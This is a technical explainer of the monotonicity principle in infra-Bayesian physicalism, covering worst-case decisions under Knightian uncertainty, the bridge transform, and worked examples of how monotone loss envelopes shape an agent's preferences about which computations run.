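# The monotonicity principle for loss functions in infra-Bayesian physicalism

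## Agents that care about which computations run

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of rational agents that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2021. "Infra-Bayesian" refers to a way of making decisions without exact probabilities. "Physicalism" refers to how the agent sees itself, as one program among the many that the physical universe may be running. The agent cares about which computations the universe runs and what they output. In the original theory, its values must also obey the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations never makes an outcome worse, with the outputs of all programs held fixed. The agent therefore cannot act on a preference against running a computation, such as a simulation of a person in agony. In a 2022 podcast interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy called the principle "the weirdest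 and most controversial, unclear thing about the whole framework".

This constraint follows from how the agent handles ignorance and from what it can know about which programs are running. Kosoy and Appel did not set out to impose it.

### Deciding by the worst case

An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every possibility a single probability. It also gives each outcome a loss, a number that is higher for worse outcomes, and picks the action with the lowest expected loss.

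The Ellsberg paradox is a case where single probabilities describe people's choices poorly. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People usually value a bet on the second urn less than the same bet on the first, whichever colour the bet is on. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, points out that no choice of probabilities reproduces this. If red has probability q, a ticket that pays $100 on red is worth 100q dollars and a ticket that pays $100 on black is worth 100(1 − q) dollars. The two values add up to $100 for either urn, so the tickets on the second urn cannot both be worth less than the matching tickets on the first.

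The alternative is to describe the agent's belief by a set of probability distributions, without weighting them by likelihood. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Suppose the agent believes only that the chance q of drawing red from the second urn is between 0.3 and 0.7, and a ticket that pays $100 on red costs $40. Refusing the ticket gives a loss of 0 whatever the urn contains. Buying it gives an expected loss of 40 − 100q dollars, which is −30 if q is 0.7 and +10 if q is 0.3. The agent refuses because the worst-case expected loss is $10 if it buys and 0 if it refuses. A Bayesian who settles on q = 0.5 expects to gain $10 and buys the ticket.

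The general rule works the same way. For each action, the agent finds the largest expected loss that any distribution in the set allows, then chooses the action for which this loss is smallest. This resembles a game against an opponent who picks the distribution after seeing the action, but the opponent need not exist. For Kosoy, it only represents caution about the part of the uncertainty that has no probabilities assigned to it. The sets are closed and convex, meaning that they include their boundary and every weighted average of their members. Adding those points never changes the worst-case expected loss.

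Averaging over the set would turn the agent back into a Bayesian, whose guarantees hold only if the true environment is among the hypotheses it started with. An agent that lives inside the world it is modelling can't expect that, since it is smaller than the world and cannot hold an exact description of it. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a 2025 essay, gives a betting example. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega, an excellent predictor, decides which question to ask. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes his answer has no influence on the truth, so he expects to gain five cents and takes the bet. But he would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time. If Omega picks a question he will get wrong in the other three quarters, Bob loses an average of 47.5 cents a round overall.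 Ingrid, who is infra-Bayesian, keeps in her set every way in which Omega might choose. Each bet then has a negative payoff in the worst case, so she declines.

An agent can have both ordinary probabilistic uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working example in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In it, an ordinary mixture takes a weighted average of hypotheses, while a Knightian mixture pools them and takes the worst case. Physicalist agents also combine the two, putting ordinary probabilities on rival theories of the world and leaving Knightian uncertainty inside each theory.

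Kosoy and Appel replace probability distributions with contributions, which are measures whose total is at most one. A contribution can be thought of as a probability distribution that may have lost some of its mass, for example because a calculation ruled out some outcomes. An ultracontribution is a closed, convex set of contributions that also contains every contribution smaller than one of its members. Its expected loss is the largest expected loss over the set. When losses are not negative, including the smaller contributions does not raise this maximum, so the rule from the urn still applies.

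### Why Kosoy and Appel left the Cartesian picture

Most theory of artificial agents assumes what Kosoy calls a Cartesian boundary between the agent and its environment. The agent sends actions across the boundary and receives observations, and nothing else crosses it. A hypothesis for such an agent has to predict its observations, which the laws of physics alone do not do. Quantum field theory, for example, describes fields, but not what a particular camera will record when it turns two degrees to the right. The agent also needs bridge rules, which translate from the physics to its own inputs and are far more complicated than the physics.

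A Cartesian agent is supposed to prefer simple hypotheses, but it defines everything by its own experience, which can make a contrived hypothesis look simple. In an example from Kosoy's interview with Filan, somebody throws a towel over the agent's camera and every pixel turns black. The agent now considers the hypothesis that physics stays the same except when all pixels are black, at which point the fine-structure constant changes. A physicist would find this crazy, because covering a camera could not matter to fundamental law, and writing the exception in physical terms would take an enormously contrived theory. But "all pixels black" is a very short description in terms of the agent's inputs, so the exception adds hardly any complexity and the agent takes it seriously. The agent also has no way to ask where it came from, so a theory such as evolution, which explains how it came to exist,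 has nothing to explain.

A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe from outside, with no privileged observer. The agent knows its own source code and, instead of relying on bridge rules, looks for places where the universe runs that code. If the universe runs it with a red room as input, the hypothesis predicts that the agent sees a red room.

De Blanc (2011) observed in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that an agent's goal may refer to things in its current model of the world, and may no longer be well defined when the agent replaces that model. For example, an agent that wants paperclips might learn that the world consists of quantum fields, and that the best physics doesn't include paperclips. One could give every physical theory a translation from fields to paperclips, but that translation would be another bridge rule, with the same problem as in the towel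 example.

Kosoy and Appel assigned value to computations instead of physical states, because a program is the same program whether the machine running it is made of quarks, strings or something not yet conceived. To define a paperclip maximiser, someone first writes down a model of physics in which "paperclip" has a definition. The agent then wants the universe to run computations of that model with many paperclips in them. The translation is still needed, but it is now part of the goal's definition, which stays fixed when theories change, rather than part of the hypotheses, where each new theory could change it. An agent can also care about things it never observes, such as the suffering of a person it will never meet. A Cartesian loss cannot directly express this because it depends only on actions and observations.

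### Programs, outputs and what the world leaves open

To say that a universe runs some computations and not others, the theory needs a way to write that down. Take just two programs, P and Q, each of which outputs 0 or 1. Write 01 for the case in which P outputs 0 and Q outputs 1. There are four such cases:

Γ = {00, 01, 10, 11}

Each member of Γ is a computational universe, which assigns an output to every program under consideration. The letter y stands for a member of Γ, usually the one that gives the correct outputs. Some programs run forever and output nothing, but each member of Γ assigns them an output anyway. Kosoy told Filan that this is harmless because no evidence about that output will ever turn up.

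The second ingredient is α, a subset of Γ that represents the manifest facts. It contains the computational universes that the physical world leaves open. For example, a machine might run P and light a lamp if the output is 1. A lit lamp rules out 00 and 01, because P outputs 0 in both. If nothing else in the world depends on either program, α = {10, 11}. A program is running exactly when it has the same output in every member of α, so P is running and Q, whose output differs between the two members, is not.

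| Manifest facts α | What is running |
|---|---|
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | neither program |
| {00, 01} or {10, 11} | P only, with output 0 or 1 respectively |
| {00, 10} or {01, 11} | Q only, with output 0 or 1 respectively |
| {00}, {01}, {10} or {11} | both programs |

A smaller α means more programs are running, because each running program rules out the universes inconsistent with its output. No programs run when α is all of Γ, and all of them run when α has only one member. Two sets can be compared only when one contains the other. For example, {00, 01} and {00, 10} each have one program running, but neither counts as "more" than the other.

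The other six non-empty subsets of Γ describe in-between cases. With α = {00, 11}, the world determines that P and Q have the same output, but not what that output is. With α = {01, 10, 11}, it determines only that at least one of them outputs 1. Neither program is running in these cases, but the world still carries some information about their outputs. "More is running" is therefore shorthand for "more facts about computations are manifest".

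A full description of an outcome is a pair (y, α) with y in α, since the correct outputs must be among those the world leaves open. The toy example has 32 such pairs, eight for each y. In the pair (00, {00, 01}), α specifies that P runs and outputs 0 while Q does not run, and y specifies that Q would have output 0 if anything had run it. The monotonicity principle compares pairs that differ only in α.

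### Loss as a function of computations

The loss of a physicalist agent is a function L(y, α). An agent that wants P to run could have a loss of 1 when P is not running and 0 when it is, so that L(00, {00, 01, 10, 11}) = 1 and L(00, {00, 01}) = 0. An agent that wants Q not to run could have a loss of 1 when Q runs and 0 otherwise. This second loss is a valid function on the 32 pairs, and a problem arises only when the agent forms beliefs about α, which it does through an operation that Kosoy and Appel call the bridge transform.

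L takes only y and α as inputs, so it cannot depend on how the universe carries out a computation. A simulation of a thing therefore counts as the thing. Filan asked Kosoy about two worlds. World A runs on quantum mechanics and contains a simulation of a classical universe; world B runs on classical mechanics and contains a computer that simulates the quantum one. Kosoy agreed that the agent's loss cannot really distinguish them. The agent also cannot want chairs if the world is fundamentally classical and sofas if it is fundamentally quantum. Kosoy granted that one may find this objectionable, or liberating because it removes the worry that we might be living in a simulation and so not be real. It is a substantial commitment, because the theory cannot express the preference of someone who wants their friends to exist in the flesh and would feel cheated by a perfect simulation of them.

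### Identical runs count once

The same feature of L makes the loss the same whether a program runs once or eighty times on the same input. A program's output is either the same throughout α or it isn't, and a second machine running the same program on the same input rules out no further universes, so α doesn't change. Runs on different inputs count separately. For example, an agent that sees a red room and an agent that sees a green room are separate entries in the list of programs.

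Kosoy's defence is that the number of copies was never a well-defined quantity. For example, it is unclear whether running a mind on a computer with thicker wires creates more of that mind. Two servers running the same mind in separate rooms look like two copies, and perhaps they still do when they sit side by side in one room. A single computer that calculates every byte twice, to guard against errors from cosmic rays, looks like one copy, but it is hard to find a principled point between these cases where two copies become one. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the same position the Ignore-Copies view and supports it with the same argument.

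*Quantity of experience* (Bostrom 2006) makes a serious case for the opposing view, that copies can be counted. Bostrom imagines taking a computer that runs a mind and splitting each of its copper wires lengthwise. Drawing an imaginary plane down a wire changes nothing, and moving two already insulated halves apart changes nothing important. Bostrom argues that adding the insulation turns one mind into two, because each half could then respond to different inputs independently of the other. This gives an answer to both of Kosoy's cases. Thick wires with no insulation make one mind. So do components that work in parallel but merge their results after every elementary step, as in a machine that checks each byte as it goes. Two separate servers make two minds, even in the same room. A leaky insulator leaves cases in between, and Bostrom accepts that there can be a fractional number of identical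 experiences. Copies are therefore hard to count in Kosoy's cases, but it doesn't follow that there is nothing to count.

Bostrom's moral objection is harder to answer. If identical experiences count only once, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, provided that the original exists somewhere. In an infinite universe, where chance produces every possible brain state, nobody could add any pain. The objection can be partly answered. A hypothesis on which everything runs regardless adds roughly the same loss to every option, so a physicalist agent decides by the hypotheses on which its choice affects what runs. The agent can therefore still choose between options, but a second copy of the brain in pain still leaves α, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

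## How the theory decides what is running

In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a program is running if the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. The lit lamp from the earlier example would have stayed dark if program P had output 0, so the world is running P. If the world would look the same no matter what program Q output, there is no sign that it is running Q.

This notion of running covers more than a processor executing instructions. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2025 essay, gives the example of multiplying 7 by 9. That computation is running if anyone has ever typed it into a working calculator, done it in their head, or laid out 63 things in a 7-by-9 grid, because each of these leaves something in the world that depends on the answer.

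An agent uses the same test to find its own code in the world. Suppose it will lift its left or right hand when it sees a red room. Kosoy told Filan that a hypothesis predicts the red room if the physical world differs depending on whether the agent's program outputs "left" or "right".

A program that computes 7 × 9 could not have output anything other than 63, so it is strange to suppose that its output had been different. The theory avoids impossible arithmetic by relying on the agent's ignorance. An agent that hasn't worked out a program's output has Knightian uncertainty about it, so its belief is a set that includes contributions for each possible output. To suppose that the output is 0, the agent keeps only the contributions that give no probability to any other output. It can then do the same for an output of 1 and compare the physics in the two cases.

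### A joint belief about outputs and physics

The comparison requires a belief that connects outputs to physical states. Each theory of the world has its own set Φ of possible physical states. A state x in Φ is a whole history of the universe, not a snapshot. For a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule, Φ could contain every way of filling in the grid across all time steps.

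A hypothesis Θ is an ultracontribution over pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. The correlation between y and x matters most. Suppose somebody runs a program without knowing what it will output. They don't know what number will appear on the screen either, but they know it will match the output. Kosoy told Filan that this kind of correlation reveals which computations are running. Nobody has to specify in advance which physical situations count as which programs. The agent starts with a prior that covers many possible correlations, including none at all, and uses its evidence to narrow them down.

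Kosoy and Appel use the bridge transform to turn a belief about pairs (y, x) into a belief about triples (y, α, x), where α is the set of computational universes consistent with the physical world.

### The definition

The bridge transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), is a set of contributions over triples. Kosoy and Appel's Definition 1.1 states which contributions belong to it. A contribution θ is in Br(Θ) if and only if it meets two conditions:

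1. θ gives mass only to triples (y, α, x) in which y is a member of α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, the following procedure turns θ into a member of Θ. Replace y with s(y) in every triple, leaving α and x as they are. Discard the mass of every triple whose new y is outside its α. Then drop α, keeping only the pairs (y, x).

In symbols, the second condition is

pr χ (s × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ for every s: Γ → Γ

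where (s × id)∗ does the replacing, χ does the discarding and pr drops α.

Every pair (y, α) already had to meet the first condition. The second is a swap test, which gives α its meaning. If α contains two computational universes, nothing physical determines which is correct, so swapping one for the other should produce a situation that the original hypothesis also allows. A swap to a universe outside α would contradict the manifest facts, so the hypothesis doesn't have to allow the result, and the procedure discards it.

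For example, suppose the lamp is lit exactly when program P from earlier outputs 1, nothing depends on program Q, and the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about both outputs. If 10 means that P outputs 1 and Q outputs 0, the hypothesis allows a lit lamp with 10 or 11, and a dark lamp with 00 or 01. Now consider a contribution that puts all its mass on one triple, with y = 10 and the lamp lit.

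| α | Result of the swap test |
|---|---|
| {10, 11} | passes, since swapping 10 for 11 gives a lit lamp with 11, which the hypothesis allows |
| {00, 10} | fails, since swapping 10 for 00 gives a lit lamp with 00, which the hypothesis rules out |
| {10} | passes, since every swap to another universe leads outside α and drops out |

With α = {10, 11}, P is running and Q is not, as expected. But α = {10} also passes, and with it both programs are running, even though the hypothesis doesn't connect Q to anything physical.

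Kosoy and Appel offer the swap reading as intuition, but they did not arrive at the definition that way. They say that most of the justification comes from the transform's mathematical properties, so whether the transform should allow Q to run depends on how desirable those properties are.

### One program and an unreliable lamp

Most evidence about a program is less clear than a lamp that always shows the output. Suppose P is the only program, so Γ = {0, 1}, and the lamp responds to P's output as follows.

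| | Lamp dark | Lamp lit |
|---|---|---|
| P outputs 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| P outputs 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Here it is 0.3, since changing P's output changes the probability of a dark lamp from 0.7 to 0.4. The two distributions overlap by the remaining 0.7, because whatever P outputs, the lamp is dark with probability at least 0.4 and lit with probability at least 0.3.

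Proposition 2.5 uses this overlap to split the lamp's behaviour into two parts. One part, with weight 0.7, is the same for both outputs. In the other, with weight 0.3, the lamp is dark if P outputs 0 and lit if P outputs 1. A machine could work this way by running P with probability 0.3 and otherwise setting the lamp at random, dark with probability 4/7 and lit with probability 3/7. According to the proposition, no split can give the part that depends on the output a weight below 0.3.

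The weight could also be larger. Another machine might run P every time and then garble the answer, so that a 0 lights the lamp three times in ten and a 1 leaves it dark four times in ten. It would produce the same table. The lamp's behaviour therefore shows that P must run at least 30% of the time, but doesn't rule out that P always runs.

The bridge transform gives the same answer. Suppose the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about P's output and knows the table. P is not running when α = {0, 1}, and Proposition 2.6 states that the largest probability of this is one minus the total variation distance, or 0.7. The proof in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I*, an appendix to the 2021 work, constructs a contribution that reaches this value. With the numbers from the table, it is:

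| y | α | Lamp | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0} | dark | 0.3 |
| 0 | {0, 1} | dark | 0.4 |
| 0 | {0, 1} | lit | 0.3 |

If the swap leaves y at 0, the lamp is dark with mass 0.7 and lit with mass 0.3, as in the table for output 0. If the swap changes y to 1, the row with α = {0} drops out because 1 is not in that set. This leaves a dark lamp with mass 0.4 and a lit lamp with mass 0.3. The table for output 1 allows up to 0.4 for dark and 0.6 for lit, and an ultracontribution contains everything smaller than its members, so the result is in Θ. The contribution passes, and its rows with α = {0, 1} have a total mass of 0.7.

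No contribution can put more than 0.7 total mass on α = {0, 1}. Any such mass on a dark lamp remains after a swap that sets y to 1, and Θ gives a dark lamp at most 0.4 when the output is 1, so this part is at most 0.4. Any such mass on a lit lamp remains after a swap that sets y to 0, and Θ gives a lit lamp at most 0.3 when the output is 0, so this part is at most 0.3.

The largest probability that P *is* running is 1. If α is {0} in every row of the table above, P is certain to be running, and the test is satisfied. A swap that leaves y alone gives the same result as before. A swap that changes y to 1 removes all the mass, and the contribution with no mass belongs to every ultracontribution.

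This reasoning doesn't depend on the numbers in the lamp's table, so the result holds for any table. For example, if the lamp is dark half the time whatever P outputs, the two distributions are identical, but the largest probability of "running" is still 1.

| Lamp's behaviour under the two outputs | Total variation distance | Largest probability of "not running" | Largest probability of "running" |
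|---|---|---|---|
| identical | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| no overlap | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Kosoy told Filan that when two distributions overlap, the size of the overlap determines the probability that the universe is running the program. Under Proposition 2.6, however, the overlap determines only the largest probability that the program is *not* running. In the example, contributions that have lost no mass can give "running" any probability from 0.3 to 1, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty over that range.

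### More could always be running

The step that made P run for certain works for any hypothesis and any number of programs. For any contribution in Θ, it attaches to each pair (y, x) the smallest possible set of manifest facts, α = {y}. A swap that changes y then leads outside α, so it can only remove mass, and the result stays in Θ. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* uses this construction to show that Br(Θ) always exists and that dropping α from it gives exactly Θ. The construction also implies that Br(Θ) always includes the possibility that every program is running. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the 2021 operation the "liberal" bridge transform, to distinguish it from an alternative that does not always include this possibility.

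Proposition 2.4 covers the cases in between. It states that Br(Θ) is downward closed in α, which means that a contribution in Br(Θ) stays there if some or all of its mass is moved from triples (y, α, x) to triples (y, α′, x), where α′ is a smaller set that still contains y. A smaller α means that more is running, so if the transform allows some computations to run, it also allows more of them to run. In the lamp example, one can move the 0.4 on a dark lamp from α = {0, 1} to α = {0}, which lowers the probability of "not running" from 0.7 to 0.3.

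Downward closure in α allows mass to move to triples in which more is running, without reducing the total. It is separate from the rule that an ultracontribution contains everything smaller than its members, which allows mass to be removed.

Kosoy and Appel rank a contribution η below θ if every non-negative function that never falls as α grows has an expected value under η no higher than under θ. In their statement of the proposition, Br(Θ) contains every contribution ranked below one of its members. Kosoy proved that this ranking amounts to moving mass and possibly losing some. The proof treats the mass as a flow through a network of pipes and uses a standard theorem about the largest flow a network can carry.

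Proposition 2.4 holds because a contribution fails the swap test only if too much mass ends up on some pairs (y, x). Shrinking α makes more swaps lead outside it, so less mass survives. A contribution that passed with the larger sets must therefore pass with the smaller ones. The argument doesn't work in reverse, because enlarging α lets more mass survive. This is why a connection between P and the lamp can limit the probability that P is not running, but nothing can limit the probability that P is running.

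The agent can therefore be certain that a program is running, but never that a program is not running. This restricts what the agent can want.

### Why Kosoy and Appel accepted this

A coarse description of the world may leave out details that depend on further computations. For example, a description in terms of tables and lamps omits what each atom is doing, and the atoms in a table may carry information about a program that the table's visible features don't reveal. If the agent had concluded from the coarse description that the program was not running, a more detailed description would prove it wrong.

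The lamp can be wired to light when P outputs 1 or to light when P outputs 0. In either case, anyone who knows the wiring can tell the output from the lamp. Suppose that a coin flip decides the wiring, and that a description of the world includes the lamp but not the coin. The lamp is then lit half the time whatever P outputs, so the two distributions are identical and the largest probability of "not running" is 1.

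A finer description includes the coin. If heads means normal wiring, an output of 1 leads to heads with a lit lamp or tails with a dark one, and an output of 0 leads to heads with a dark lamp or tails with a lit one. No state is possible under both outputs, so the largest probability of "not running" is now 0. P was running all along, and the bridge transform had left that possibility open, so the finer description only removed possibilities.

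Proposition 2.10 states that this always happens. Let Φ₂ be a set of detailed physical states, Φ₁ a set of coarser ones, and t the function that takes each detailed state to the coarse state it belongs to. If Θ is a hypothesis about the detailed states, then

(id × t)∗ Br(Θ) ⊆ Br((id × t)∗ Θ)

On the left, the agent works out what is running from the detailed description and then forgets the detail, while on the right it forgets the detail first. Every possibility on the left is also on the right, so an agent that starts with the coarse description never has to bring back a possibility it has excluded. Kosoy and Appel trace downward closure to this requirement. They wanted a hypothesis about macroscopic objects to agree in this way with a consistent hypothesis about atoms, which would be more informative about what is running.

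Extra detail does not always change what the agent can conclude. Suppose the finer description adds the positions of dust grains near the lamp, which depend on P's output only through whether the lamp is lit. Anyone who knew the state of the lamp could simulate the dust without running P. Kosoy and Appel show that adding such detail does not change the belief about y and α.

A hypothesis can also become more informative without any change to its physical states, because the agent has ruled out some of the contributions in it. Proposition 2.9 covers this case:

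If Θ₁ ⊆ Θ₂, then Br(Θ₁) ⊆ Br(Θ₂)

Anything that passes the swap test for Θ₁ also passes it for Θ₂, because every swap gives a member of Θ₁, and every member of Θ₁ is also in Θ₂.

This proposition alone prevents the agent from excluding "running". Suppose the lamp ignores P and the agent has no idea what P outputs. Its hypothesis Θ₂ then contains a narrower hypothesis Θ₁, in which P certainly outputs 0 and the lamp behaves the same way. Under Θ₁, α cannot contain 1, because swapping 0 for 1 would give an output that Θ₁ rules out. The only set left is {0}, so P is running. By Proposition 2.9, Br(Θ₂) must contain that possibility too. Any transform that satisfies the proposition and treats an output the agent is certain of as manifest must therefore allow for the possibility that P is running when the agent knows nothing about P.

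Both propositions express the reasonable requirement that new information should narrow down what the agent considers possible. The argument from hidden detail is less persuasive when a hypothesis is supposed to be complete. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists possible choices for Φ, including fully detailed descriptions of everything that exists according to some theory. If such a theory were true, a closer look would reveal nothing more. The bridge transform still leaves every further computation open, because Φ is just a finite set and the definition doesn't mark any description as complete. A defender can answer that an agent can never justifiably be sure its physics is complete. But that is a claim about what agents can know, and it doesn't show that a complete theory would leave further computations open.

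The coin example also shows why an agent with several theories must not average them too early. If the agent gives normal and reversed wiring equal probability and averages them into one hypothesis about the lamp, the connection to P disappears, although each theory on its own implies that P is running. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the bridge transform to each theory separately, drop the physical states, and only then average the results using the prior. This order is also necessary because theories with different sets of physical states cannot be averaged directly. They prove that the result is the same as labelling each physical state with its theory and averaging first. The labels preserve the connection between the lamp and P, just as including the coin does.

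### Why ordinary probabilities make nearly everything run

The bridge transform needs Knightian uncertainty about outputs. If a hypothesis is a single probability distribution, as it would be for a Bayesian agent, the transform implies that nearly every program is running, whatever the physical world is like.

Suppose again that the lamp does not depend on P, but the agent gives each output of P a probability of exactly 0.5. The hypothesis contains this distribution and everything smaller. Suppose also that a contribution in the bridge transform has lost no mass and gives a mass of 0.1 to triples with y = 0 and α = {0, 1}. Under a swap that changes 0 to 1 and leaves 1 as it is, this 0.1 is kept, because 1 is in α, and moves to output 1, which already had 0.5. The total of 0.6 exceeds the 0.5 that the hypothesis allows, so the contribution fails the test.

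The same is true for any positive mass in place of 0.1, and for any number of programs. If a contribution has lost no mass, every α in it must have exactly one member, so every program is running. An agent with Knightian uncertainty avoids this because its hypothesis also contains a distribution in which P outputs 1 for certain, which allows the swapped mass.

"Nearly" is needed because some contributions have lost mass. With the 50–50 distribution, a contribution that puts 0.5 on triples with y = 0 and α = {0, 1}, and nothing elsewhere, passes the swap test, but only by losing half of its mass. With ten independent programs of this kind, at most 1/1,024 of the mass can go to α = Γ, where nothing about their outputs is manifest. An agent with complete Knightian uncertainty could put all of its mass there.

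This is because a probability of 0.5 is already a definite belief about the output, and the transform does not allow definite beliefs about the outputs of programs that are not running. If α leaves several outputs open, the agent must allow for each being correct. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* explains that a belief about what is running cannot include certainty that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the world computes 7 × 9. For the same reason, an agent that knows that 2 + 2 = 4 will always conclude that the universe is running 2 + 2.

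This seems to make what is running depend on the observer. A fact about computations is manifest under a hypothesis if it holds in every contribution in that hypothesis. But a hypothesis is only what some agent believes, and physicalism was supposed to give observers no special role. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is itself part of the universe. Once it has learned the fact, its own physical state depends on that fact, so the fact really is manifest. A second agent that knows the first one reasons correctly would have to agree. This reply covers facts that an agent has learned, but a hypothesis may also include facts that no agent in the world it describes ever learns, and the transform treats those as manifest too. Kosoy and Appel left open whether physicalist agents can be proved to agree about what is running.

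## From one-sided knowledge to a monotone loss

A physicalist agent can never be certain that a program is not running, so a wish that it not run has no effect on what the agent does. Take the unreliable lamp, where program P could be running with any probability from 0.3 to 1. Suppose an agent has a loss of 1 when P is not running and 0 when it is. In the worst case P runs with probability 0.3, so the expected loss is 0.7. The agent can reduce this to 0 by rewiring the lamp to always show P's output. Now suppose the loss is 1 when P runs and 0 when it does not. In the worst case P certainly runs, so the expected loss is 1. It remains 1 even if the agent disconnects the lamp from P or smashes the lamp.

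Kosoy gave Filan the same argument in words. The asymmetry also affects how people apply the theory. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* models an agent that makes measurements on a quantum system. In that model, the highest probability that some copy of the agent observes a given history is always 1, so it can't distinguish likely histories from unlikely ones. The analysis therefore uses the highest probability that no copy observes the history.

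### How the worst case replaces a loss function

A loss function L obeys the monotonicity principle if

L(y, α′) ≤ L(y, α) whenever α′ ⊆ α and y is in α′

A smaller α means that more is running, so with the outputs y held fixed, running more never raises the loss.

Every loss function has a monotone envelope, which Kosoy and Appel describe as the nearest function that obeys the principle:

Lmax(y, α) = the largest value of L(y, α′) over all sets α′ ⊆ α that contain y

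The envelope at (y, α) is the maximum loss L assigns to any case with the same outputs in which at least as much is running. The envelope is never below L, because α is one of the sets included in the maximum. It obeys the principle, because a larger α only adds sets to the maximum. It is the lowest function with both properties, so it equals L if L already obeys the principle.

Now let B be a belief about pairs (y, α), and let B(L) be the largest expected loss that any contribution in B gives. Proposition 3.1 states that if B is downward closed in α, then

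B(L) = B(Lmax)

The second appendix of proofs to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy, 2021) proves this in a few lines. Since the envelope is never below L, B(Lmax) is at least B(L). The proof of the reverse inequality starts with the contribution in B that has the highest expected envelope. Wherever this contribution puts mass on a pair (y, α), the proof moves the mass to (y, α′), where α′ is the smaller set at which L reaches the envelope's value. Downward closure allows this move, so the new contribution is still in B. Its expected loss under L equals the original contribution's expected loss under the envelope, so B(L) is at least B(Lmax), and the two are equal.

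By Proposition 2.4, the bridge transform always produces beliefs that are downward closed in α. They remain downward closed after the agent drops the physical states and averages over its theories. A designer can still write a loss that breaks the principle, but the agent evaluates its beliefs exactly as if its loss were the envelope. Kosoy and Appel therefore thought one might as well require the loss to obey the principle from the start.

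The result also implies that two downward-closed beliefs are the same if they give the same value to every loss that obeys the principle, because they then give the same value to every loss. In proofs, Kosoy uses this to identify the bridge transform of certain hypotheses by checking only the losses that obey the principle.

### An agent that cares about two rooms

Kosoy illustrates the principle with an agent that cares about only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent has no memory, so it cannot experience going from one room to the other. Let R be the program "the agent chooses an action after seeing a red room", and let G be the same program for a green room. The universe may run neither program, one of them or both. With the outputs held fixed, the principle requires four inequalities:

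L(neither) ≥ L(only R)

L(neither) ≥ L(only G)

L(only R) ≥ L(both)

L(only G) ≥ L(both)

Running neither program must be worst or tied for worst, and running both must be best or tied for best. No inequality connects "only R" with "only G", so the agent may prefer either.

Now suppose a designer wants the agent to seek out green rooms and avoid red ones. The loss starts at 4, rises by 5 if R runs and falls by 3 if G runs. This loss breaks two of the inequalities, because running R raises it from 4 to 9 when G is not running, and from 1 to 6 when G is running.

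| What is running | Loss as written | Monotone envelope |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 4 | 9 |
| only R | 9 | 9 |
| only G | 1 | 6 |
| both | 6 | 6 |

If neither program is running, all four cases have at least as much running, so the envelope is the worst of their losses, 9. If only R is running, the envelope is the larger of the losses for "only R" and "both", which are 9 and 6, so it is 9. If only G is running, the envelope is the larger of the losses for "only G" and "both", which are 1 and 6, so it is 6. If both are running, nothing more can run, so the envelope equals the written loss, 6.

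The agent still wants G to run, because this lowers the envelope from 9 to 6 whether or not R is running. But it is indifferent to whether R runs, because the envelope includes the penalty of 5 for running R even when R does not run.

Much of what the designer wrote therefore doesn't affect the envelope. The envelope would be the same with any loss up to 9 for "neither" and any loss up to 6 for "only G".

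Indifference to R can lead the agent to make choices its designer would hate. Suppose the agent has two plans. Under the cautious plan, nothing in the world depends on R, and the agent knows only that G runs with probability at least 0.5. Under the reckless plan, R certainly runs, and G runs with probability at least 0.51. If an agent could be sure that R was not running under the cautious plan, its worst-case expected loss would be 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 for that plan and 0.49 × 9 + 0.51 × 6 = 7.47 for the reckless plan, so it would choose the cautious plan. The physicalist agent must use the envelope, which gives the cautious plan a loss of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.5. It therefore chooses the reckless plan, running R to raise the minimum probability of G by one percentage point.

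Kosoy's four cases leave out in-between sets such as α = {00, 11}, where the outputs of R and G must match but neither program is running, and the written loss is 4. Because the outputs must match, anything that reveals R's output also reveals G's, so R can't run without G. The only case where more programs run is "both", which has a loss of 6, so the envelope is 6 instead of 9. The envelope can therefore differ between two cases where the same programs are running, even when the written loss is the same.

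### What the principle leaves open

The inequalities allow ties, so the principle does not require the agent to want any particular program to run. The envelope above satisfies all four inequalities, and whether R runs makes no difference to it. An agent that wanted R to run would need a loss that falls when R runs, such as 9, 7, 6 and 4 for the four cases in the table. This loss also obeys the principle, but an agent with it would make sacrifices to get R running.

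The interview with Filan blurs this distinction. Kosoy said that physicalist agents can only be happier if more programs are running, which is true only if "happier" includes "equally happy". Filan then suggested that an agent must either prefer that a happy person's program and a miserable person's program both run, or prefer that neither does. But it can want the happy person's program to run and be indifferent to the other. It can't prefer that either one not run, as Kosoy replied.

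The principle also compares only cases with the same outputs, so the agent may care a great deal about what a running program outputs. Suppose a program simulates a student taking an exam and outputs "pass" or "fail". When the program runs, the agent's loss may be 2 if the student passes and 7 if the student fails. The principle does not restrict the difference between these two losses.

The monotonicity principle does constrain the loss when the program is not running. That loss must be at least 2 if the student would have passed and at least 7 if the student would have failed. The agent must allow for either output in this case, so the worst-case loss from not running the exam is at least 7. The agent prefers an exam that the student passes to no exam, but it cannot prefer no exam to one that the student fails. It can try to influence which result the program gives, but the risk of the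 student failing gives it no reason to prevent the exam.

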